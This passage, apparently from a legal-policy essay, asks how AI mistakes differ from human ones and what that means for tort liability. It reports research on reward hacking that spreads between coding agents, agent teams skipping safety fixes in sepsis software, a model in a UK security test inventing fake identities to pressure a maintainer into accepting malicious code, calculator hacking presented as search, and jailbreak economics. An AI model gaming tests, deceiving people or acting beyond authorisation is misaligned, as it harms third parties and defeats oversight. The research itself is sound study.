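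Abraham and Sharkey argue that the harder problem is whether to have one rule or several. Over the centuries, judges replaced many specialised rules with more uniform standards of care, but Abraham and Sharkey think AI calls for more specialised rules. Treating all AI as a product, treating it all as a service or giving it all immunity would usually be unworkable. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm.

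A mix of rules suits the evidence about strange failures better than any single rule. Product liability handles obvious malfunctions like the stove fire well. A no-fault compensation scheme of the kind Selbst expects society to need might work better for the misdiagnosed patient. Weil's argument is strongest for the few companies whose models could cause a disaster.

The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent that moves between settings. If a company's agent answers a customer's medical question, orders the wrong medicine and then hacks a supplier's website to speed up delivery, a court would have to decide where one setting ends and the next begins. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it avoids such boundaries, and Abraham and Sharkey themselves say it is an open question whether tort law can manage several rules for what superficially looks like the same technology.

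## How different AI mistakes are from human mistakes

All four views assume, to some degree, that AI systems make mistakes people would not. Their proponents mostly cite a few striking cases, such as the drone that flew out of its circle and the vending machine full of tungsten cubes. Several of their arguments depend on how common such mistakes are, which a few cases cannot show. Selbst's misdiagnosed patients, for example, lose their claims in large numbers only if the program and the doctors seldom misdiagnose the same people. Researchers have now measured some of the differences between AI and human mistakes.

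### Four contrasts

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a January 2025 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, begins with the safeguards people have built against their own errors. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. These safeguards work because people know roughly when and where other people go wrong.

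In their account, human mistakes tend to come at the edge of what a person knows. They also cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They often recognize their own ignorance, so someone who is bad at calculus is likely to answer a calculus question with "I don't know".

Schneier and Sanders argued that language models had none of these regularities. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it would sound equally confident about both. A company that wants business advice from a model therefore has to be sure both that the model understands profit and that it "won't forget what money is".

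Some AI mistakes resemble human ones. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as rewording a poll question can change people's answers. Models tend to guess familiar place names, much as people say the first thing that comes to mind. Some models, like people, remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Many jailbreaks resemble tricks that people play on one another, such as pretending to be somebody else or saying that the request is only a joke. Other jailbreaks would not fool a person. For example, researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by spelling them out in pictures made of typed symbols.

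The essay is short and contains no original measurements, and developers have replaced the models of early 2025 several times. But its four contrasts are specific enough to test.

### Counting shared mistakes

The simplest test is to give people and a model the same items and see whether they get the same ones wrong. The overlap alone is misleading, because two observers who are both usually right will agree most of the time even if their mistakes have nothing in common. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure called error consistency, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

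κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose that each is right 80 per cent of the time. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent of the items, and both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. They would therefore agree on 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, their error consistency is

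(0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A score of 1 means that the two observers fail on exactly the same items, 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative score means that they agree less often than that. If each observer gets 20 out of 100 items wrong, they would share 4 mistakes by chance, and a score of 0.25 means that they share 8.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, used this measure to compare people with 58 vision models. They wanted pictures that neither had seen before, but models now train on images from all over the web, including blurred and grainy ones. So they invented six new distortions. One rebuilds a photograph out of many small unrelated photographs, and another covers it with hundreds of coloured shapes. Nineteen volunteers in a dark room looked at each picture for two and a half seconds, then had two seconds to choose one of 16 categories,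 such as boat, dog or chair.

The best models were more accurate than the best volunteer. The top model was right about 68 per cent of the time, and the volunteer 55 per cent. But error consistency between models and people was low, ranging from 0.15 to 0.45 in the results chart and from 0 to 0.4 in the main text. Earlier researchers had found similar values for older, weaker models, so models had become more accurate without their errors becoming more like people's. Certain models could even name some objects that were almost entirely hidden by stickers, apparently by using traces of the background.

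A score of 0.15 to 0.45 is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree with each other. Li and colleagues could not measure this, because each volunteer saw a different set of pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used data in which several people classified the same pictures, so 31 models could be compared against the level of agreement between people.

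They also sorted the pictures by how difficult people found them. Observers make few mistakes on clear pictures and guess on hopeless ones, so neither kind reveals much about how they see. On the pictures in between, people's mistakes matched each other's more closely than almost any model's mistakes matched people's, and no model reached the human level overall. One person's misreading of a distorted picture therefore better predicts whether another person will misread it than whether a model will.

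How much the models' mistakes differed from people's depended on the kind of model and the difficulty of the picture. When the distortion was moderate, an older type of image network made mistakes more like people's than a newer type that was often more accurate. When the distortion was severe, the newer type was closer to people. Models trained on both pictures and words were the most consistently close to people.

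Xu and colleagues also looked at which wrong answer each observer gave. With moderate distortion, several models came close to the human level on this measure. Some pictures contain a misleading cue, such as a dog's outline that suggests a cat, which can fool both people and models. So a model's wrong answer is not necessarily bizarre, even for a picture that most people can identify.

### What the overlap means for patients

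These scores allow a rough check on Selbst's hospital example, in which doctors misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients and the program misdiagnoses 50. He expected the two groups of misdiagnosed patients to be almost entirely different people. If the mistakes were unrelated, about 5 patients would be in both groups. With an error consistency of 0.15, the number would be about 16, and with 0.45, about 37.

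If diagnostic programs make mistakes as similar to doctors' as vision models' mistakes are to ordinary viewers', Selbst overstated the difference. The problem he raised would remain, though, because a doctor would have correctly diagnosed between 13 and 34 of the 50 patients the program misdiagnosed. But results from pictures of boats and dogs are weak evidence about cancer screening, so a hospital would have to measure how much its own program's mistakes overlap with doctors' mistakes.

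Error consistency also doesn't measure how serious or how odd a mistake is. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates counted how often their network confused cats with dogs, and they call such mistakes "non-human" because they cross an obvious boundary. In skin photographs, they apply the same term to any confusion between a harmless growth and a malignant one, though they concede that people sometimes make that mistake too. In medicine, their definition therefore identifies dangerous mistakes, which may be ordinary human ones.

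Research on face recognition found that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. People's mistakes tended to come from poor light or awkward angles, while models were more prone to mistake two different people for the same person. A police officer who knows only how human witnesses go wrong might trust a model's match because the photograph was clear.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

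*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, gave 544 very simple questions to 18 models. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four that test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout.

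The researchers, who work at Google, asked each model every question six times. They then calculated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would get a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

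Part of this drop is expected, because anyone who is occasionally wrong will eventually make a mistake in a long run of tries. But the drop is smaller than it would be if mistakes were random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4 per cent of the time, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong.

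Mistakes also clustered by subject. About 73 per cent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mainly misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Pictures accompanied 58 per cent of the questions, which explains some of this concentration. But the models were also less accurate in vision, averaging 83 per cent on the first question of each family, compared with 98 per cent in mathematics and symbol handling.

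This contradicts Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI errors are spread evenly across subjects. It also limits one safeguard they proposed, asking a model the same question repeatedly. Repetition helps when a model's answers vary between tries. Across all the models, such variation accounted for about half of the shortfall on the strict test, and questions that a model never got right accounted for the rest. For GPT-6.2 Astra, asking four times instead of once raised the chance of at least one right answer only from 97.8 to 97.9 per cent.

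Within a family, though, a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one question, and it answered the others correctly every time. This supports Schneier and Sanders's point about unpredictability, because someone who saw a model count the mugs correctly in three pictures would naturally trust it with the fourth.

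Different models often failed the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together drew only 11 wrong answers. So an error that looks random to a person may be common to most leading models, whichever company built them.

### Opposite difficulties

Kelly and colleagues also had four people answer the first question of each of 315 candidate families, using only pen and paper. People and models turned out to find different things hard:

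| Type of question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbol handling | 76% | 98% |
| Vision | 84% | 83% |

The order of difficulty for models is the reverse of that for people, and the same reversal appeared across 19 narrower categories. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the tasks where models were least accurate. The percentages within a row are not comparable, because the models' figures cover only the 136 families that the researchers kept.

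The exam cannot measure how often models make strange mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that models got wrong. At least one of five leading models had to get each first question wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers had to find the failure absurd. If fewer than three of the four people could answer a family's first question, the researchers dropped that family. This removed many of the questions that people and models both find hard, so the exam overstates the difference between them. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so nobody had picked the questions to make those models fail.

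The results also do not show that people are more reliable. On the first questions that survived the selection, a single person was right 91 per cent of the time, which is lower than the top models' score on the whole exam. Nobody asked people to answer 16 related questions without a mistake, and many would surely fail.

Some of the human mistakes looked like hallucinations. When a question asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Some models also admitted doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. This does not show that hedging is a useful warning, because nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right. Models declined to give any definite answer in only 4 per cent of their failures, so the contrast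 with humans over admitting ignorance still partly holds.

Many of the models' mistakes were small. In 40 per cent of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, as when a person counting keys misses one. In another 8 per cent, the model overlooked a crucial change to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise, as a hurried student might.

### Mistakes that people and models share

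*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) reports a much closer resemblance between human and AI mistakes. In the study, 142 people and 46 language models read short stories about everyday events and chose which of two endings was more likely. In one story, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup will get colder because it isn't on the stove, but both people and models tended to answer that it would get warmer.

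People were right only 71 per cent of the time, and small changes to the story greatly affected their answers. When the story was about coffee on the table, 79 per cent realised that it would cool. When it was about stew, fewer than 1 per cent did. The logic is identical, but stew presumably makes people think of a pot on a stove. Models were similarly sensitive to such changes. The model that most resembled people, a fairly small one from Google, did poorly on largely the same types of story as people did.

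The human mistakes were not just lapses of attention. When a second group of 70 people later saw some of the questions they had got wrong, they were much more likely to repeat those mistakes than to make new ones on questions they had first got right. Some defended their wrong answers. This weakens a common argument that models cannot really be reasoning because trivial changes of wording make them fail, since such changes make people fail too.

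To look for a cause, the researchers identified parts of the small model that responded to the particular objects in a story, and other parts that responded to abstract relationships, such as north and south. Switching off the first kind quickly made the model's answers less like people's, while switching off the second kind had much less effect. They concluded that both people and models rely heavily on matching familiar patterns. They could not run this experiment on a human brain, so for people the conclusion rests on the similarity of the answers.

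The resemblance was weaker in the strongest models. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 87 per cent, and both were less like people because they avoided many common human mistakes. Li and colleagues similarly thought that vision models were now becoming less human-like as their performance improved. If this continues, familiar mistakes will become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that jurors would not expect.

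The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different abilities. The stories with two possible endings tested common sense, which language models learn from text that people wrote, so it makes sense that they also learn people's habits of thought. The distorted pictures and coffee mugs tested vision, which people develop by moving around in the world. A language model can therefore misjudge the soup story as a person would and still miscount mugs in a way that no person would.

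### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

A mistake can look familiar without responding to a familiar remedy, and the law needs it to do both. A juror can judge a tired driver because she knows what tiredness is like, but the limit on lorry drivers' hours works only because rest cures tiredness. In recent experiments on groups of AI agents, some human-looking failures responded to human remedies, while others responded only partly.

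Psychologists have long known that people in a group are less likely to act in an emergency because each expects somebody else to, an effect they call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect among agents running Anthropic's Claude models. They asked either a single agent or a manager agent with eight programmers to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

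The instructions set two conflicting targets for the software, which was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and meeting the cost target.

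Teams of agents made worse choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 1 point for one older model and about 5 points for another. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. Some decided that the problem was outside their part of the job. These habits statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between single agents and teams.

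The most reliable fix used methods familiar to human managers. The researchers had the manager agent write a document setting out the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change anybody's code. Together, these steps brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. Other common human methods, such as reviewing each other's work or talking in a group chat, did not work reliably.

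The explanation was less convincing for a second task, a program that recommended news articles. Teams again did worse, and the same combination of measures usually helped, but diffusion of responsibility consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested no models from other companies, so nobody yet knows whether the measures work for them.

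### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied another failure that sounds human. He gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty automatic test that no correct program could pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could dishonestly write code that produced the answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

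Among agents running a small OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, and 94 per cent cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Vaid compares this to research on social norms that found people are more willing to break a rule when they see others break it with approval.

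An honest agent could also reduce cheating, as an honest colleague can in a human office. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But a warning helped much less once the system had marked a cheat as accepted, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

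Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats and showed the results to other agents. About a third of the agents that saw a cheat, nearly always labeled as failed, cheated anyway, which is several times the rate among agents that worked alone. The law is often based on the hope that people who see a wrongdoer caught will behave better, but here some agents seem to have learned how to cheat from the record of a rejected cheat.

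Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be true. The agents may have treated acceptance as permission, as people would. Or they may have copied the cheat because it was the only code they could see that passed the test, which would also explain why rejection did not stop them. The comparison with people is indirect because no human programmers did the same tasks and the rejected agents did not lose anything a person would care about.

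The behaviour also varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted one, it reported the faulty test instead. People differ in honesty too, but an employer can change a setting to switch from one AI model to another that has never cheated, and it cannot replace its entire workforce that way.

### A deception that looked human

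A more serious case of misconduct that looked human happened by accident between 25 and 28 July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well AI agents could hack. The institute had given the agents access to the internet. It counted 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to a passage of its technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

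In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. According to a statement quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service, the agent created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer noticed the problem and refused. The institute knew of no real-world harm, but said it had never seen such serious unprompted deception of a real person.

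The people running the test had also made a mistake, but an ordinary one that a jury would easily understand. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the incident with others at AI companies and told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

It would also understand what the agent did, because con artists have long invented false identities and pressured their victims. The agent's conduct would probably have been a crime if a person had done it, so it would count as a malfunction under Ramakrishnan's first test. A human tester might have an excuse if he thought the maintainer was a character in a training exercise and so saw nothing wrong in what he did. He would be expected to stop as soon as he learned that she was real. In August, the institute (AISI) could not yet say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional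 scenario.

The answer affects what might have prevented the attack. If the agent thought it was in an exercise, a clear statement that the maintainer was a real person might have stopped it, as with the human tester. If it already understood that she was real, or if that made no difference to what it did, the statement would not have helped.

Some people would also keep attacking after learning that their victim was real, but courts and employers know of other things that might stop them, such as the fear of prison or of losing a job. A model has no liberty or salary to lose. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute is instead restraining its agents from outside by building real-time monitoring and tighter network controls into future tests.

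## Who can predict AI failures, and how precisely

A mistake can be unlike anything a person would do and still be easy to predict. No child who can spell would count seven Ds in "DEEPSEEK", as a language model did, but anyone who knows that these models receive text in chunks can guess that they will miscount letters. Kelly and colleagues also found very easy questions that the same model got wrong every time. Ordinary human mistakes can be impossible to predict individually. For example, nobody could have said on which day the Kentucky pharmacist would forget to lock the basement door.

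His employer could have predicted the kind of mistake, because people forget doors. With good records, it might also have estimated the rate, perhaps once in 5,000 deliveries. It could not have predicted the single instance, and accident law never required it to. Part of the dispute about foreseeability comes from confusing the kind of mistake, its rate and the single instance. Selbst's claim that a doctor cannot tell which diagnosis is wrong is consistent with Herbosch's claim that a developer knows some will be.

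### What users infer from one answer

Someone who watches a colleague solve a calculus problem can usually trust her with arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such inferences about language models. Participants in an online survey read a question and estimated how likely a model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, literature and law.

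Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind. The changes that did occur were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn to predict them. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT could tell which was which about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Vafa and his co-authors then used BERT as a stand-in for people and checked whether eight models succeeded where people would expect them to. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. They also scored the models for a cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure of it. GPT-4 then came last, with 0.379, because its good answers had made people too confident about its other answers. Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first, with 0.392.

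The gap on the cautious scale is small, the simulated users had seen only one answer each, and developers have long since replaced these models. Later findings are mixed on whether people still judge AI as they would a person. In laboratory experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's success on mathematics problems was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on how hard the problems were for people to predict ChatGPT's performance, and they could continue to do so after seeing many results.

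If people think this way, a failure on an easy task should damage their trust more than a failure on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 people who could use an AI system to produce diagrams. The researchers made the system fail 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the time. People used it less when it failed more often, but failures on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than failures on hard ones. Diagrams may differ from mathematics here. Neither result settles whether today's strongest models still mislead cautious users the most.

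Most people know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,500 people in which 70 per cent thought AI made mistakes at least sometimes and only 2 per cent thought it never did. Recognising a particular mistake is harder. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) became worse at spotting errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible.

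People who configure a chatbot for others also have trouble predicting how it will behave. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted a chatbot's character from the instructions they had given it. They did better than chance but were too optimistic, and they underestimated how much the chatbot would flatter its users.

### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Developers can test a model thousands of times before release, which is one reason Rane thinks they are best placed to foresee harm. But even a perfect test result proves less than it seems to. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes 10,000 independent tests in a row is

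(1 − p)^10,000

A system that fails 3 times in 10,000 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. A clean result on that many tests rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the developer could not tell from the tests. To rule out a rate above one in a billion with the same confidence, the developer would need about three billion clean tests, all of them resembling real use.

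A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on one try in a thousand, because it generates its words partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from each test prompt by measuring the probability that the model would comply. They also looked at how the highest probabilities rose as they added more prompts.

Suppose a developer tests a model with 1,000 prompts that ask for a recipe for poison gas. The riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a 10⁻³ chance of getting it, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a 10⁻² chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have a chance of about 10⁻¹·³³, or 5 per cent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻⁰·⁸⁹, or 13 per cent. The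 developer can therefore forecast harmful answers even if the model refused every request in the test.

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They assumed that the later prompts would be of the same sort as the earlier ones. They also applied the method to real prompts labelled "toxic", to forecast how likely a reply was to begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that if one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a million tests will probably miss it, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred such prompts.

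Schwarzer and Niekum retrained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, rather than improving the forecast itself. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the retraining reduced the squared forecasting error about 60-fold. Developers may therefore have some control over how predictable their models are, which supports Abungu's argument that opacity is partly a design choice.

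### A forecast checked against real use

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of model misbehaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, then counted them again in real conversations after the new model was released. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

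The method was especially useful when a new model behaved differently from the last one. For types of forbidden content whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. For many kinds of misbehaviour, though, the rate barely changed, and assuming it would stay the same worked about as well as the simulation.

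The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues report that their method would have discovered the habit before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to have it. For the later GPT-5.4, OpenAI already knew to expect this behaviour but predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

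The simulation also cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. But outsiders can also use the method. When the simulation used public conversations instead of OpenAI's private data, its average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An expert witness with access to a model could therefore give a court a rough failure rate without relying on the developer's word.

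Such a rate would apply only to a particular kind of use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would give answers that used excessive computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the prompts and the model. So a hospital cannot assume that a rate measured on the general public's prompts applies to its doctors' prompts.

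### Attackers choose their inputs

An average failure rate is of little use against someone who is trying to make a model fail. Suppose again that one prompt in a hundred million makes the model fail. Ordinary users who send a billion prompts will cause about ten failures. An attacker who finds one of these prompts can send it a thousand times and cause a failure every time. The developer's estimate was correct, but only for people who aren't trying to cause failures.

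Attackers can also repeat an attack until it works. If a jailbreak succeeds 1 per cent of the time, an attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of at least one success. For deliberate attacks, the time or money an attacker needs is a better measure than the success rate of a single attempt. FAR.AI, for example, estimated that some models' safeguards would fail for under $300. A developer can usually predict the kind of attack and roughly how much time or money it would take, but not how often attackers will try it.

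### Predicting the single failure

A deployer would most like to know which answer is wrong before anyone acts on it. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained additional models to do this for an image classifier. One uses the classifier's probabilities for each possible answer to flag likely errors. Another predicts whether a flagged error crosses a dangerous boundary, such as calling a malignant growth harmless. If so, the system switches to the most probable answer on the other side of the boundary.

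This reduced dangerous errors by 34.1 per cent in photographs of skin and by 12.6 per cent in images of prostate tissue. But most of the dangerous errors remained, and only 66 per cent of the flagged skin diagnoses and 49 per cent of the flagged prostate diagnoses were wrong.

Predicting whether a particular run of an AI agent will fail seems to be harder. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) examined 2,840 attempts by seven models to fix software problems, each still in progress after 20 steps. They trained programs to predict failure from the agent's work so far. Given one attempt that failed and one that succeeded, these programs identified the failure about 62 per cent of the time. A score based only on how many other models had failed at the same problem did so 92 per cent of the time. Reading the agent's work did not measurably improve predictions that already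 accounted for the problem's difficulty and which model was working on it.

Attempts at the same problem still varied a great deal. In a separate collection of runs, two older models tried each of 522 problems at least four times. Problem difficulty explained 53 per cent of the variation in results, and differences between runs explained 42 per cent. A deployer can therefore learn which jobs are risky, but may not be able to tell when a normally reliable agent is failing on a particular run. Shi and Assunção used fairly simple predictors, and better ones may be more accurate.

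*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It trained models to read another model's reasoning once and predict, among other things, whether that model would give the same answer if asked again. The trained models outperformed simpler methods. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so a consistent answer isn't necessarily right.

Asking a model about its own limits is not a reliable way to predict its failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could do. All of them remained overconfident after repeated failures, although some of Anthropic's Claude models became much less so.

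### Invented cases as a tipping point

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, a March 2026 paper on legal authorities that language models invent, argues that even a single failure may be calculable. It attributes such inventions to a tipping point, reached after a predictable number of steps, at which a model switches from sound legal analysis to fabrication. Its example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that did not exist.

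The argument uses a drastically simplified language model. It can produce only four types of content, and the researchers assign each one a set of coordinates:

| Type of content | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Neutral facts | (0.4, −0.3, 0) |
| Correct law | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| Unsettled legal question | (−0.2, −0.2, 0) |
| Fabrication | (0.9, 0.5, 0) |

At each step, the model takes a weighted average of everything so far. It scores each type by multiplying the type's coordinates by the matching coordinates of the average and adding the results, then produces the type with the highest score. It begins by repeating facts and moves on to correct law. After six pieces of correct law, the average is about (0.590, −0.107, 0). Correct law now scores 0.8 × 0.590, or 0.472, while fabrication scores (0.9 × 0.590) − (0.5 × 0.107), or 0.477, so the model starts inventing cases. A lawyer who checked only the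 opening paragraphs would have found nothing wrong.

The arithmetic shows that a sudden switch can happen without randomness, but the result depends on coordinates that the researchers chose rather than measured in a working product. If the first coordinate for fabrication were 0.7 instead of 0.9, this model would never start inventing cases. The model has a single component and always picks the top score, while commercial models have billions of parameters and usually choose their words partly at random. The researchers call it an intentional simplification and argue, by analogy with physics, that tipping points should also occur in full-sized models. They report no test on a commercial system, so nobody can yet use their formula to predict when ChatGPT will invent a case.

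The paper's advice that lawyers check every citation doesn't depend on its formula. Several courts have already punished lawyers who cited invented cases in filings, and bar associations have issued guidance on the risk.

### What the law can do with kinds and rates

The Hand formula can be applied when the probability of an injury is known, even if nobody can predict who will be injured. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. Tests suggest that 1 answer in 100,000 will recommend a dangerous dose, and the chain expects two million questions a year, so it can expect about 20 dangerous answers. If one in ten of these leads to a $200,000 injury, the expected loss is $400,000 a year. Having pharmacists review the answers about doses would cost $150,000 a year and catch nearly all the errors. Under the formula, skipping the review would be negligent, even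 though the chain could not know which customers would get the wrong dose.

If the true rate is a tenth of the forecast, the expected loss is only $40,000 and the review costs more than it saves. An error of that size is quite possible with current methods, so two honest experts could disagree about whether the chain was careless. Cheap precautions are easier to judge. For example, an automatic check against published maximum doses that cost $10,000 and caught most of the errors would be worthwhile on either estimate.

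Knowing the kind of failure can be enough to support a duty to test for it. A court would need to describe the harm at a useful level of detail, such as an overdose caused by a wrong answer, and ask what a reasonable developer would have done to measure the risk.

A duty to warn should take account of what users already know. Telling them that AI can make mistakes adds little, since most of them already think so. They are less likely to expect that a model that can solve difficult mathematics will miscount the tablets in a photograph. A useful warning would name the kinds of task on which users are likely to trust a model too much because it does well on other tasks.

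The deployer may be better placed to limit use, because it knows how much a failure would harm its business and can keep records of failures. Even if it cannot find out how often an agent will make a disastrous payment, it can cap the payments. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system's safeguards as a proxy for the care that people took. A court would then need to know which failures the safeguards should have addressed, and it could use evidence about the kinds and rates of failure to decide.

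But if the pharmacy chain pays for the review and one dangerous answer still gets through, the injured customer, like Selbst's patient, may have no negligence claim.

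## Whether liability changes what developers and users do

A pharmacy chain may skip a $150,000 review of its chatbot's answers, even if skipping it would be negligent, because its managers do not expect injured customers to win in court. A court ruling does not itself change the chatbot's answers, so damages can prevent its mistakes only by changing the behavior of people, including the engineers who test it, the managers who release it and the customers who rely on it.

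AI failures are in one respect easier to deter than human lapses. A developer deciding whether to repair a known flaw is thinking about damages, often with figures available, while a person who lapses is not. A single repair can also protect every user.

### More care or less activity

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a lorry driver who takes a long route to a shop because it is prettier. He may drive with perfect care, but each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Hardly any court would call his choice of route negligent. If he had to pay for every injury he caused, he would take the long route only when he enjoyed it enough to outweigh the added risk.

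Suppose a developer has already made every repair worth its cost, and its model still causes an average of 2 cents of harm per use. Adding the model to a free game would bring 100 million more uses and earn the developer $1 million, but would cause $2 million of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer can add the model without paying for that harm. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 million, so it would leave the model out. Leaving it out is better overall only if players would have gained less than $1 million from having the model in the game.

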